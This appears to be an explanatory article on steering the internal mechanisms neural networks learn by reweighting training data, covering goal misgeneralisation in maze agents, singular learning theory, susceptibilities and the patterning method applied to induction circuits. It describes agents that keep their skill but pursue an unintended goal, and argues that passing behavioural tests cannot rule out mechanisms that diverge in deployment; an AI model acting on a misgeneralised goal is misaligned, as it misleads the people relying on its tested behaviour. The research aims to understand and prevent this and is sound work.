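# Steering What a Neural Network Learns Inside by Changing Its Training Data

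## How training data can favour one internal mechanism over another

Steering a neural network through its training data means choosing training examples to control how the network computes its answers. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example but compute them differently, and then behave differently on new kinds of input. If developers could choose the internal mechanism by choosing the data, they would have some basis for predicting how a system will act in untested situations. Experiments on small networks show that training data can influence which mechanism a network learns, but it is much less clear how far anyone can predict or control that influence.

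### Networks, training and internal structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input (a sentence, a picture of a maze) into an output (the next word, a move) through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights start random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of what the developers want. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a small batch of examples, calculates which slight change in each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes those changes, and repeats many thousands of times. The examples come from a training distribution, which determines what kinds of input occur and how often. Inputs of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

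In reinforcement learning, the network, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training increases its expected reward. Regret, the counterpart of loss, is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best achievable reward.

The procedure a trained network follows forms in its weights during training, without anyone writing it, so researchers have to look for it afterwards. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, they often study components called attention heads. At each point in a text, these heads pick out earlier words and carry information forward from them. One head might attend to the previous word, while another might find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came next. Heads that work together on an identifiable computation form a circuit. Circuits and similar learned rules make up the network's internal structure.

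### Two ways to reach the cheese

Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The agent could learn a mechanism for going to the cheese or one for going to the corner. Both earn the same reward whenever the cheese is in the corner, so those mazes don't determine which one the agent learns. The two mechanisms can be distinguished only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, because an agent that has learned to go to the corner will then miss it.

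Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early version of this experiment, in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent still navigated the mazes competently but went to the corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skill in new situations but does not pursue the intended goal. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally sits at the far right, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. The maze agent was harder to correct, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region around the corner.

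Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much contrary evidence is needed to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. They varied the share of mazes that separate the two goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents still learned to seek the corner until the share reached about 10%. When the misleading landmark was a dish instead of a corner, 1% was enough. They also proved that if the separating mazes are rare enough, an agent that always heads for the corner has an average score within a small tolerance of the best possible, because it loses reward only in those mazes. Training can therefore end with the wrong rule even if that rule doesn't fit the data perfectly.

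In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a simpler version of the task, an open grid without inner walls. They mixed episodes with the cheese in the corner and episodes with the cheese anywhere. When the cheese could be anywhere in 60% of episodes, the agent typically began by moving up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. The change from one stage to the next was fairly abrupt. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have been competent but would have had the wrong goal.

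These findings mostly describe behaviour, and treating the agent as following a single rule is a simplification. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the Langosco experiments that had been trained with the cheese always inside a 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. The network went to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

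### From data to behaviour in four links

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues from such cases that patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of learning, learning selects an internal structure, and this structure determines how the network generalises. Some of these four links are better supported than others.

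The loss landscape gives the loss for every possible setting of a network's weights. That loss is by definition an average over the training distribution, so changing the distribution changes the landscape. The network's design also matters because it determines which functions the weights can represent.

For the second link, the position paper relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Such a learner maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours those fitting the data well. Each region of the map around a solution has a cost, and the lower the cost, the more probability the region holds. For large n the cost is approximately

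n·L + λ·log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss of the solution, and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights nearby. A solution with a low LLC sits in a broad basin where many weight changes do little harm, and in this sense it is simple. Between two solutions of equal loss, the one with the lower LLC ends up with more probability. A simple solution can even beat a more accurate one. If its loss is higher by ΔL and its LLC lower by Δλ, it holds more probability for as long as

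n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

The maze example shows how training data affect this inequality, with regret replacing loss because the learner is an agent. The corner rule does worse only in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so ΔL is roughly proportional to the share of those mazes. If Δλ = 200 and ΔL = 0.05, the accurate rule overtakes the simple one at about 43,000 examples. If those mazes are ten times rarer, the crossover moves to about 530,000. This is only a sketch, because changing the data would also change the LLC.

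Measurements on real training runs agree with the theory in outline. Over 25 runs of the grid task, Elliott and colleagues estimated an average LLC of 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell from each stage to the next. But SGD is not Bayesian inference, and nobody has established how closely its results track the posterior. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the correspondence a hypothesis. In small networks trained on a toy dataset, *Almost Bayesian* (2025) found that SGD solutions gather where the LLC is lower, though their distribution matched the posterior only after a correction with an adjustable parameter. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". The second link is therefore proven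 only for an idealised learner, and remains a working assumption for SGD, where its qualitative predictions have held up better than any exact equivalence.

Evidence for the third link comes from small language models. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated an LLC for each head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. The curves began alike and then separated, and heads with similarly shaped curves did similar jobs. When the researchers recomputed the estimates on computer code alone, they identified one head that had partly specialised in patterns common in code. They acknowledge that no one knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the values. Timaeus, the research organisation behind much of this work, regarded the basic predictions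 as verified after its research in 2024, but added that this did not establish whether the techniques would scale to frontier models or improve safety.

The fourth link is the claim that researchers can find a recognisable structure in a network that predicts its outputs on new inputs. This is a stronger claim than saying that those outputs depend on the network's weights and design, which is always true. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested it on 79 small transformers that turned English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. Attention patterns on sentences like those in training predicted which rule a model would apply to sentences where the rules disagree. Yet disabling the attention heads with those patterns did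 not change the model's behaviour on those sentences. A structure can therefore reliably indicate which rule a model follows without implementing that rule, so changing the structure may not change the rule.

### Why passing tests is not enough

From this chain, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot give assurance for widely deployed, general systems. If two internal structures produce the same outputs on every test input, testers cannot tell from the results which one the network contains, and the two will differ on some inputs in deployment. According to the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, networks with equal loss can use different mechanisms, and networks that behave the same in training can behave differently in use. Better specification does not remove the difficulty. Even where the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to the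 data, the inequality above allows a simpler, less accurate substitute to be favoured when the number of examples is finite.

The conclusion needs a qualification, because behavioural testing works when someone knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues discovered the corner-seeking agent this way, by moving the cheese. The argument is therefore strongest for systems used in so many ways that nobody can list the variations in advance.

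The failure of tests also does not show that understanding structure would succeed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two opposing views, that trial and error will continue to suffice and that the understanding they call for is out of reach. They answer the first with the example of steam engines, which tinkerers improved for decades until higher pressures and fatal accidents made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison is suggestive, but it is little evidence of whether theory can explain networks as it explained heat. They concede much of the second view, calling it quite plausible that the degree of understanding needed for safety is intractable. The four links as they stand could not support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

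### What counts as a data intervention

*SLT for AI Safety* (2025) lists three inputs to deep learning: the architecture together with the loss function, the optimiser, and the training data. A data intervention changes the training data by reweighting, removing, adding or editing examples, which affects which mechanism forms. Developers can also act on a mechanism that already exists. They can alter the network's weights, for instance by deleting a head, or leave the weights unchanged and alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input.

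Changes to the training data are harder to distinguish from changes to the training objective. Doubling an example's weight in the loss has the same average effect as including the example twice, so reweighting counts as a data change even though programmers implement it in the loss. A method tested by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is harder to classify. They replaced the usual objective, the highest average reward, with the smallest worst-case regret. An adversary searches for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and training concentrates on those. When separating mazes made up 1% of the underlying mix, every version of this method produced cheese-seeking agents, and ordinary training did not. In practice, the new objective worked by giving the agent more of the separating mazes. It also required that the adversary be able to find such mazes and that the reward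 in them be trustworthy.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use an even broader definition, counting most current alignment methods as ways of shaping data. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The broader definition makes their argument general, but it also makes it harder to tell which ingredient produced the result in a given experiment.

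### Affecting, predicting and aiming

Discussions of data and internal structure often conflate three claims, the weakest of which is that data affect internal structure at all. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) provide independent support for this claim in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using the same question-forming task. They kept the question examples fixed and changed only a side task in which the model copied statements. When the copied sentences included none with a clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 training runs failed to learn the main-clause rule. When every copied sentence had that form, the runs strongly favoured the rule. All the models scored 100% on ordinary test questions. This evidence is again behavioural, but so sharp a switch between rules is hard to explain unless the computation inside also changed.

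The maze and coin results do not show that researchers can predict the effect of training data before they train. Researchers found the thresholds of 2%, 10% and 1% in different games by trial rather than by calculating them beforehand. Chance also makes prediction harder. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of copied sentence, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and some swung between them, although the runs differed only in their random seed. With data of that kind, researchers could at best predict how likely each outcome is.

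The strongest claim is that developers can choose an internal structure and work back to the data that will produce it. Being able to predict the effects of data does not guarantee this, because the available examples may offer no way to reach the chosen structure, or the change that reaches it may disturb other parts of the network. *SLT for AI Safety* accordingly lists how data determine what a model learns and how to choose data to control it as separate questions, and offers only as a hypothesis that the chain from data to algorithms can be even partly inverted. The most direct attempt at such an inversion is patterning, Wang and Murfet's method, which measures how a network's internals respond to small shifts in the data and then solves for the shift that should produce a chosen change.

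## Calculating which data would produce a wanted internal change

Patterning finds the required change in the data by solving linear equations whose coefficients come from measurements on a trained network. Developers then train a new network on the changed data. Most of the mathematics is older than deep learning. Physicists use the identity behind the method to predict how a magnet responds to a field, and statisticians use it to calculate how much a conclusion depends on a single observation.

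### Describing a network by averages

A trained network is one point, w*, in the space of all possible weights. The loss at w* measures how well the network performs but reveals little about how it computes its answers. The loss at nearby points reveals more. Some weights can change freely without raising the loss, some only if others change to compensate, and some hardly at all. Wang and Murfet build on the hypothesis that this pattern encodes the network's internal structure, and they use the posterior to measure the pattern.

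The posterior assigns each setting w of the weights a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w)) · π(w)

Here n is the number of examples and L(w) is the loss, as before, and π(w) is the prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss, and a smaller β spreads it over weights that fit less well. The full posterior covers every solution the network might have learned, far too many to explore. Researchers therefore use a prior that peaks at w* and falls off with distance, which gives the local posterior around one trained network.

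An observable φ is a function that assigns a number to each setting of the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ denotes its posterior average. One natural choice is the loss on a set of test questions. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced another that isolates a single component, such as an attention head. It measures how far the loss rises above L(w*) as the component's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. The average of this observable, multiplied by nβ, approximates an LLC for that component alone.

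A list of observables gives a list of averages, μ, which serve as coordinates for the network's internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses averages rather than the observables' values at w* itself because averages depend on the shape of the loss around w*, and because researchers can calculate how they change when the data distribution changes.

### Reading the response from existing fluctuations

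Suppose developers replace a small fraction h of the training data with examples from another distribution, such as computer code. The average loss at w changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility of φ to this change is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, taken at h = 0

Measuring the derivative directly would mean sampling a new posterior for every change that anyone might consider, but a short calculation avoids this. The new data multiply the posterior probability of w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which for small h is about 1 − nβhΔL(w). After rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one, the new average of φ is about

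(⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩)

To first order in h, this equals

⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Everything on the right-hand side is evaluated under the old posterior. If weight settings with high φ tend to do worse on the new data, adding that data makes them less probable, so ⟨φ⟩ falls. If φ and ΔL are uncorrelated, ⟨φ⟩ does not change to first order.

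Suppose the posterior contains only two equally probable settings, one with φ = 1 and ΔL = −0.1 and the other with φ = 3 and ΔL = +0.1. The covariance is then 0.1, so if nβ = 10, the formula predicts that ⟨φ⟩ will fall by 1 per unit of h. Mixing in 10% new data should therefore lower ⟨φ⟩ from 2 to 1.9, and the exact answer is 1.9003. Replacing all the data should lower it to 1, but the exact answer is 1.24. The susceptibility is the slope of ⟨φ⟩ at h = 0, so predictions based on it can be far off for large changes in the data.

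In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate the idea with a system whose internal structure they know, the Ising model, which is a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They simulate a 20×20 grid divided by a wall with a single gap, and use covariances alone to work out which half a chosen magnet belongs to. At intermediate temperatures, the magnet's covariance with its own half reaches more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which the whole grid aligns, correlations pass through the gap and the ratio drops towards 1. Covariances can therefore reveal hidden structure only at a suitable temperature, and researchers likewise have to choose β for neural networks.

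### One measurement for each training example

The new data can be a single example z. If ℓ(w) is the loss on that example, its susceptibility is

χ_z = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The susceptibility to any new distribution is the average of the per-example values χ_z over that distribution. Gordon, Murfet and colleagues established this for models of text in *Towards Spectroscopy*. A researcher who has measured χ_z for every training example can therefore calculate the first-order effect of any reweighting without sampling again. The values average to zero over the training distribution itself, because adding more of the same mix changes nothing.

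In a language model, an example is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a head's susceptibility after subtracting the head's mean. If the result is negative, changes to the head that make the token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict that token. They call this expression. If it is positive, changes that make the token more probable tend to raise the overall loss, as if the head normally held that token back, which they call suppression.

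The researchers tested the approach on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight heads in each layer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, arranged the susceptibilities in a token-by-head matrix, and looked for the combinations of heads that varied most across tokens. These combinations separated the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence as it went before, from heads that predict common short sequences. Earlier studies had already identified these roles by other methods, and the agreement is good evidence that the measurements reflect real structure in this small model.

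### Estimating susceptibilities with SGLD

Nobody can compute the posterior of a real network exactly, so researchers draw samples from it. SGLD starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (s/2) · [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

where s is the step size, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, and the noise is random with variance s. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the term with γ pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Ideally, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

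At each draw, researchers record the observables and the loss on every example of interest. The estimated susceptibility is the negative of the covariance, across draws, between an observable and an example's loss relative to the average loss. One set of chains therefore serves all the examples. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that most of the computation goes into running the network over the whole dataset at each draw.

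Observables for single heads need more work. They require two chains, one that varies only the head's own weights and one that varies all the weights to supply a baseline. The usual estimate also omits a constant factor that differs between heads and would be hard to compute. Researchers remove its effect by dividing each head's susceptibilities by their standard deviation across examples. A target set in these units specifies a change relative to how strongly the head responds to data in general, rather than an absolute change.

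### From measured response to data intervention

Let the rows of a matrix χ stand for observables and its columns for groups of data, or for single examples. If dh lists the change in each group's share of the training data, the observables change by

dμ = χ dh

This leaves out the constant nβ, which only sets the scale. Used in this direction, the equation is a tool for interpretability, because it connects kinds of data to parts of the network. Patterning fixes dμ, the target, and solves for the data:

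dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ. Examples usually far outnumber observables, so many reweightings would reach the same target, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no reweighting reaches the target, it gives the smallest of those that come closest.

For a worked example, suppose that two observables respond to three equal groups of data as follows.

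| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Observable B | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Each row sums to zero, as it should when the groups together make up the training data. The target change lowers A by a small amount ε and raises B by the same amount, so dμ = (−ε, +ε).

When the rows are independent, as here, the pseudo-inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹, where χᵀ is χ with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying each row by itself gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and multiplying one row by the other gives −2 − 2 + 1 = −3. So χχᵀ has 6 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere, and its inverse has 2/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 elsewhere. Applied to the target, the inverse gives (−ε/9, +ε/9). These are the amounts of each row to combine:

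- Group 1: 2·(−ε/9) − 1·(ε/9) = −ε/3
- Group 2: −1·(−ε/9) + 2·(ε/9) = +ε/3
- Group 3: −1·(−ε/9) − 1·(ε/9) = 0

The answer is dh = (−ε/3, +ε/3, 0). Multiplying back confirms that A changes by 2·(−ε/3) − 1·(ε/3) = −ε and B by −1·(−ε/3) + 2·(ε/3) = +ε.

With ε = 0.1, group 1 shrinks from 33.3% of the data to 30% and group 2 grows to 36.7%. Developers can do this without collecting new data by weighting the three groups' examples by 0.9, 1.1 and 1 in the loss. Adding the same amount to all three entries of dh would also satisfy the equations, but it would only change the total weight of the data, which the smallest solution keeps the same.

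The equation determines the direction of the intervention better than its size. Elliott and Murfet write the weight of example i as 1 + αs_i, where s_i comes from the pseudo-inverse and α sets the strength. If α is too large, some weights become negative or the linear approximation fails, so researchers tune it by trial and error. So far they have changed the data once, before training the new network, though Wang and Murfet also envisage adjusting it continually during training.

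### Weak directions and unreachable targets

The singular value decomposition shows which targets are easy to reach. It splits the matrix into pairs, each with a pattern of reweighting and a pattern of change in the observables. Reweighting the data along one pair's reweighting pattern changes the observables only along the matching pattern of change. The pair's singular value, σ, is the size of that change per unit of reweighting. To invert the matrix, one splits the target into these patterns of change, divides the amount of each by its σ, and reweights the data by the result along the matching reweighting pattern.

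In the worked example, moving weight from group 2 to group 1 raises A and lowers B, with σ = 3. Moving weight from group 3 equally to groups 1 and 2 raises both observables, with σ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The target (−ε, +ε) uses only the stronger response. Raising both observables by ε is a target of the same size, but developers would need the reweighting (ε/3, ε/3, −2ε/3), which is 1.73 times as large overall as the one for (−ε, +ε).

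Because of the division by σ, a change that the data influence only weakly needs a large reweighting. In the second layer of Baker and colleagues' transformer, the leading pattern accounted for 99.14% of the variation in standardised susceptibilities and the next one for 0.39%. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so the same amount of change along the weaker pattern would need about 16 times as much reweighting. The linear approximation may not hold for a reweighting that large.

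Some targets cannot be reached this way. If A and B both responded to the data as (2, −1, −1), every reweighting would change them by the same amount, so none could raise one while lowering the other. The pseudo-inverse would then return no change to the data for the target (−ε, +ε). Such a target might still be reachable with new kinds of examples, or with a change too large for the linear equation to describe.

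Measurement error makes this case risky. Suppose the true responses are identical, but noise makes the measured response of B (2, −0.97, −1.03). The measured matrix now has a second singular value of about 0.03, and the pseudo-inverse returns roughly (−0.3ε, +33.5ε, −33.2ε). Even with ε = 0.01, following this answer would remove almost all of group 3, although no reweighting can produce the wanted change.

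Ridge regularisation guards against this by replacing the factor 1/σ with

σ / (σ² + r)

where r is a small positive number. When σ² is much larger than r, the two factors nearly agree. When σ² is much smaller, the new factor stays small where 1/σ would explode. With r = 0.1, the spurious answer shrinks to about (0, +0.3ε, −0.3ε), while the answer to the original worked example shrinks by only 1%, to (−0.33ε, +0.33ε, 0). The price is that ridge regularisation also damps weak responses that are real, and nothing in the matrix tells researchers which of the small singular values are noise.

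### Changing the odds between two solutions

So far the target has been a change near one solution. Patterning can also aim to change which of two solutions the network learns, by changing their LLCs.

The exact definition of the LLC, written λ, uses the volume of the set of weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than some tolerance. In the limit of small tolerances, halving the tolerance divides this volume by 2^λ. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in all d directions, halving the tolerance divides each radius by √2 and the volume by 2^(d/2), so λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't rise at all contributes nothing to λ, and one in which it rises with the fourth power of distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. Neural networks have many such directions, so λ can be far below d/2.

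The same volumes determine how much posterior probability a solution holds. At β = 1, the region around w* has probability proportional to the integral of exp(−nL(w)) over that region. The integrand is exp(−nL(w*)) times a factor that is close to one only where the excess loss is below about 1/n. The volume of weights that meet this condition shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the integral, is therefore approximately nL(w*) + λ log n, the cost that decided between the two rules in the maze. Watanabe's full formula adds a term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. When solutions A and B have equal loss, the terms in n cancel and the posterior odds are roughly

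P(A) / P(B) ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If A's LLC is lower by 2, with 1,000 examples the odds favour A by about a million to one, ignoring factors that the approximation leaves out. Doubling the data multiplies these odds by four.

The LLC can serve as a target because it, too, is approximately a posterior average:

λ ≈ nβ⟨L − L(w*)⟩

*The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced a practical estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and applied it to linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, image models and language models. Since the LLC is an average of this kind, each training example has a susceptibility for it. Developers can look for data that raise the unwanted solution's LLC without changing the wanted one's. With 10,000 examples, raising the unwanted solution's LLC by 0.5 would shift the odds against it by a factor of about 100. The added data need not contradict the unwanted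 solution, as the separating mazes did. Both solutions can still fit every example perfectly, and the data change only how tightly the loss constrains the weights around each.

### How this relates to influence functions

Statisticians have long asked what would happen to a fitted model if one observation counted for slightly more. The classical influence function answers without a posterior. Extra weight on example i moves the minimum of the loss a little, and an observable φ changes by

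−∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w*)

for each unit of added weight. Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. The inverse Hessian converts the example's push into a movement of the minimum, which goes far in flat directions and hardly at all in steep ones. The gradient of φ converts that movement into a change in the observable.

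This formula can't be applied directly to neural networks, because their loss is completely flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse. A common remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. For large models H is also too big to compute, and the usual approximations simplify its structure, which causes errors that more data can't remove.

Kreer and colleagues avoid H by calculating how the posterior average of φ changes, instead of its value at the minimum. This gives the Bayesian influence function, −Cov(ℓ_i, φ). The per-example susceptibility is the same apart from a constant factor, except that it subtracts the average loss from ℓ_i. It does so because a susceptibility moves weight to one example from the rest of the data, while an influence function only adds weight to that example. When φ is the loss on a test example, the Bayesian influence function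 measures how training on example i would affect performance on the test example.

Where H does have an inverse, Elliott and Murfet show that the susceptibility equals the classical influence function divided by nβ, plus smaller terms. For the LLC, however, the two methods give different results. The loss has zero gradient at its minimum, so when φ is the excess loss L − L(w*), the classical formula gives zero for every example. The susceptibility is not zero, and it depends on finer features of the landscape, including how the curvature varies. A classical influence function therefore could not guide an intervention on the LLC, even with a perfectly computed Hessian.

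The Bayesian version has its own sources of error. Sampling accurately around a solution with many flat directions is known to be difficult. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose β and γ, which help define the local posterior.

### What Elliott and Murfet prove

For a fixed dataset, the rate at which an observable's posterior average changes with an example's weight is exactly −β times the covariance of the observable with that example's loss. This holds for any n and any posterior, and it is directly relevant to patterning, which reweights a fixed dataset.

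*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that, in a particular limit, the estimate also describes the response for the underlying data distribution from which the dataset was sampled. The difference between the estimated and true susceptibilities converges to zero in probability as nβ grows without bound and β goes to zero. Setting β = 1/log n, as Watanabe did in related work, satisfies both conditions. The ordinary Bayesian posterior fails the second condition because it keeps β at 1.

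The proof assumes a bounded weight space and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals a power series near every point. Both the loss and the change in the data must have finite fourth moments, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails. The observable's average square across examples must not exceed a fixed multiple of its average. Under somewhat stronger moment conditions, the estimator is also unbiased in the limit. H need not be invertible, so the theorem can cover neural networks where classical results fail.

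The theorem implies that the absolute difference vanishes, but this does not guarantee a small percentage error in a real measurement. Where H has an inverse, the susceptibilities of observables such as the excess loss also shrink towards zero as nβ grows. Convergence may be slow too. One error term in the proof is of order √β, which is still about 0.27 for a million examples with β = 1/log n. The constant in front of this term is unknown, so 0.27 is not an estimate of the actual error.

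Elliott and Murfet also examine the inversion step, where a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of χ†. The pseudo-inverse jumps when a singular value changes from zero to a tiny positive number, as in the noisy example above. Ridge regularisation with a fixed r removes the jump, and they prove that the reweighting calculated from data then converges to the one the true matrix would give with the same r. That limit is still a damped version of the exact answer. Letting r shrink as the data grow would require knowing that the true singular values are bounded away from zero, and they leave that case open.

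All of these results assume exact samples from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet do not analyze the error that SGLD adds, but they cite earlier work showing that SGLD with a constant step size stays biased however long the chain runs.

### The assumptions behind the method

To get from a measured matrix to a new network with the wanted mechanism, patterning relies on several assumptions:

- The observables reflect the mechanism that developers care about. The equation places no limit on side effects in anything they did not measure.
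- The change in the data is small enough for linear response to hold, yet large enough to alter what the network learns.
- The trained weights w* lie close to a local minimum of the loss.
- SGLD samples the local posterior well enough, with suitable values of β, γ and the step size.
- Susceptibilities measured around one finished network also apply to a new network that learns from the reweighted data from the start.
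- Ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours.

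## Strengthening or suppressing a circuit in a small language model

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on the induction circuit, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. They published the experiment in January 2026, and the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The induction circuit was a convenient first target because researchers already knew how it works and could detect it without susceptibilities.

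### How the circuit continues a repeated phrase

Suppose a news story introduces a witness called Marta Okonedo. The surname rarely follows "Marta" in other texts, so a language model gives it a low probability the first time. When "Marta" appears again later in the story, the surname is much easier to predict, because it followed "Marta" before. The induction circuit makes this prediction in two steps:

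- In the first layer, previous-token heads pass information from each token to the next. The position of "Okonedo" therefore carries the information that "Marta" came just before it.
- In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to the position carrying that information, and raises the probability that "Okonedo" comes next.

The circuit is easy to test because it can copy pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where only copying helps predict the next token. The usual measure is the prefix-matching score, which is the average share of a head's attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first copy. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1.

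### Choosing which tokens to reweight

Wang and Murfet used the same 3-million-parameter transformer as Baker and colleagues. The strongest pattern in its susceptibilities moves all heads together and mostly separates the beginnings of words from their endings. The next strongest, called the second principal component, contrasts the five heads of the induction circuit with the other eleven and, in the data, repeated pairs of tokens with word endings. Baker and colleagues found the same split between heads in four networks trained from different random seeds.

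Wang and Murfet targeted a change along this component. For such a target, the patterning equation returns the data pattern paired with the component, so they could score every training token by its position on the component. Tokens that complete a repeated pair tend to have strongly negative scores. In an abstract about an enzyme, for example, rare biochemical terms have the most negative scores, but only from their second appearance onwards.

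The strongest induction tokens, those scoring below −2, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1. Weights changed linearly between those two scores, so at the highest setting a token scoring −1 had a weight of 2.5. A token with weight 0 stays in the text and can still help the network predict later tokens, but the network is no longer trained to predict it. Wang and Murfet trained four networks at each setting. To save computing time, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it until about step 20,000.

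This procedure follows the equation only loosely. The exact solution would also change the weights of tokens with positive scores, and a factor of 0 or 4 is a larger change than linear response assumes. The experiment therefore tests whether the calculated direction is right, but not whether the effect has the predicted size.

### What happened to the circuit

At weight 0, induction heads barely formed, and their susceptibilities to repeated pairs were about a tenth of normal. At weights 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The previous-token heads in the first layer showed a similar pattern.

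| Weight | Induction heads | Variance explained by second component (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost absent | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1, often three | 2.16% |

The explained variance shows that the circuit is missing at weight 0, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. It is lower at weight 4 than at weight 1, even though the circuit is stronger at weight 4. It also varies between networks trained without reweighting. The original network, which trained for 50,000 steps, has a value of 2.24%, so the gap between it and the weight 1 network is almost as large as the gap between weights 1 and 4.

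The suppressed networks might also have formed the circuit with more training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original network formed it over two stages of training, the second of which ended at step 17,500. Training of the new networks stopped only about 2,500 steps later, so the experiment cannot clearly show whether the circuit was prevented from forming or only delayed for a long time.

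### Side effects and cost

Suppressing the circuit with weight 0 also changed the network's susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The change for word endings makes sense because the component that supplied the scores contrasts word endings with repeated pairs. At weights 2 and 4, susceptibilities for the other kinds of token stayed fairly close to normal.

Wang and Murfet also compared the loss on ordinary text, using one network per setting. The unweighted network had the lowest loss, lower even than the networks with stronger circuits, and the network trained at weight 0 had the highest. The loss began to differ from the unweighted network's around when the circuit normally forms for weights 0 and 2, and sooner for weight 4.

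Scoring the tokens took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the original network. Training took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one text through the network, while measuring the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 7.7 billion. The researchers drew a separate set of 1,200 samples from the posterior for each of the 16 heads, so they had to run every text through the network about 19,200 times. At that rate, 7.7 billion passes cover only about 400,000 texts.

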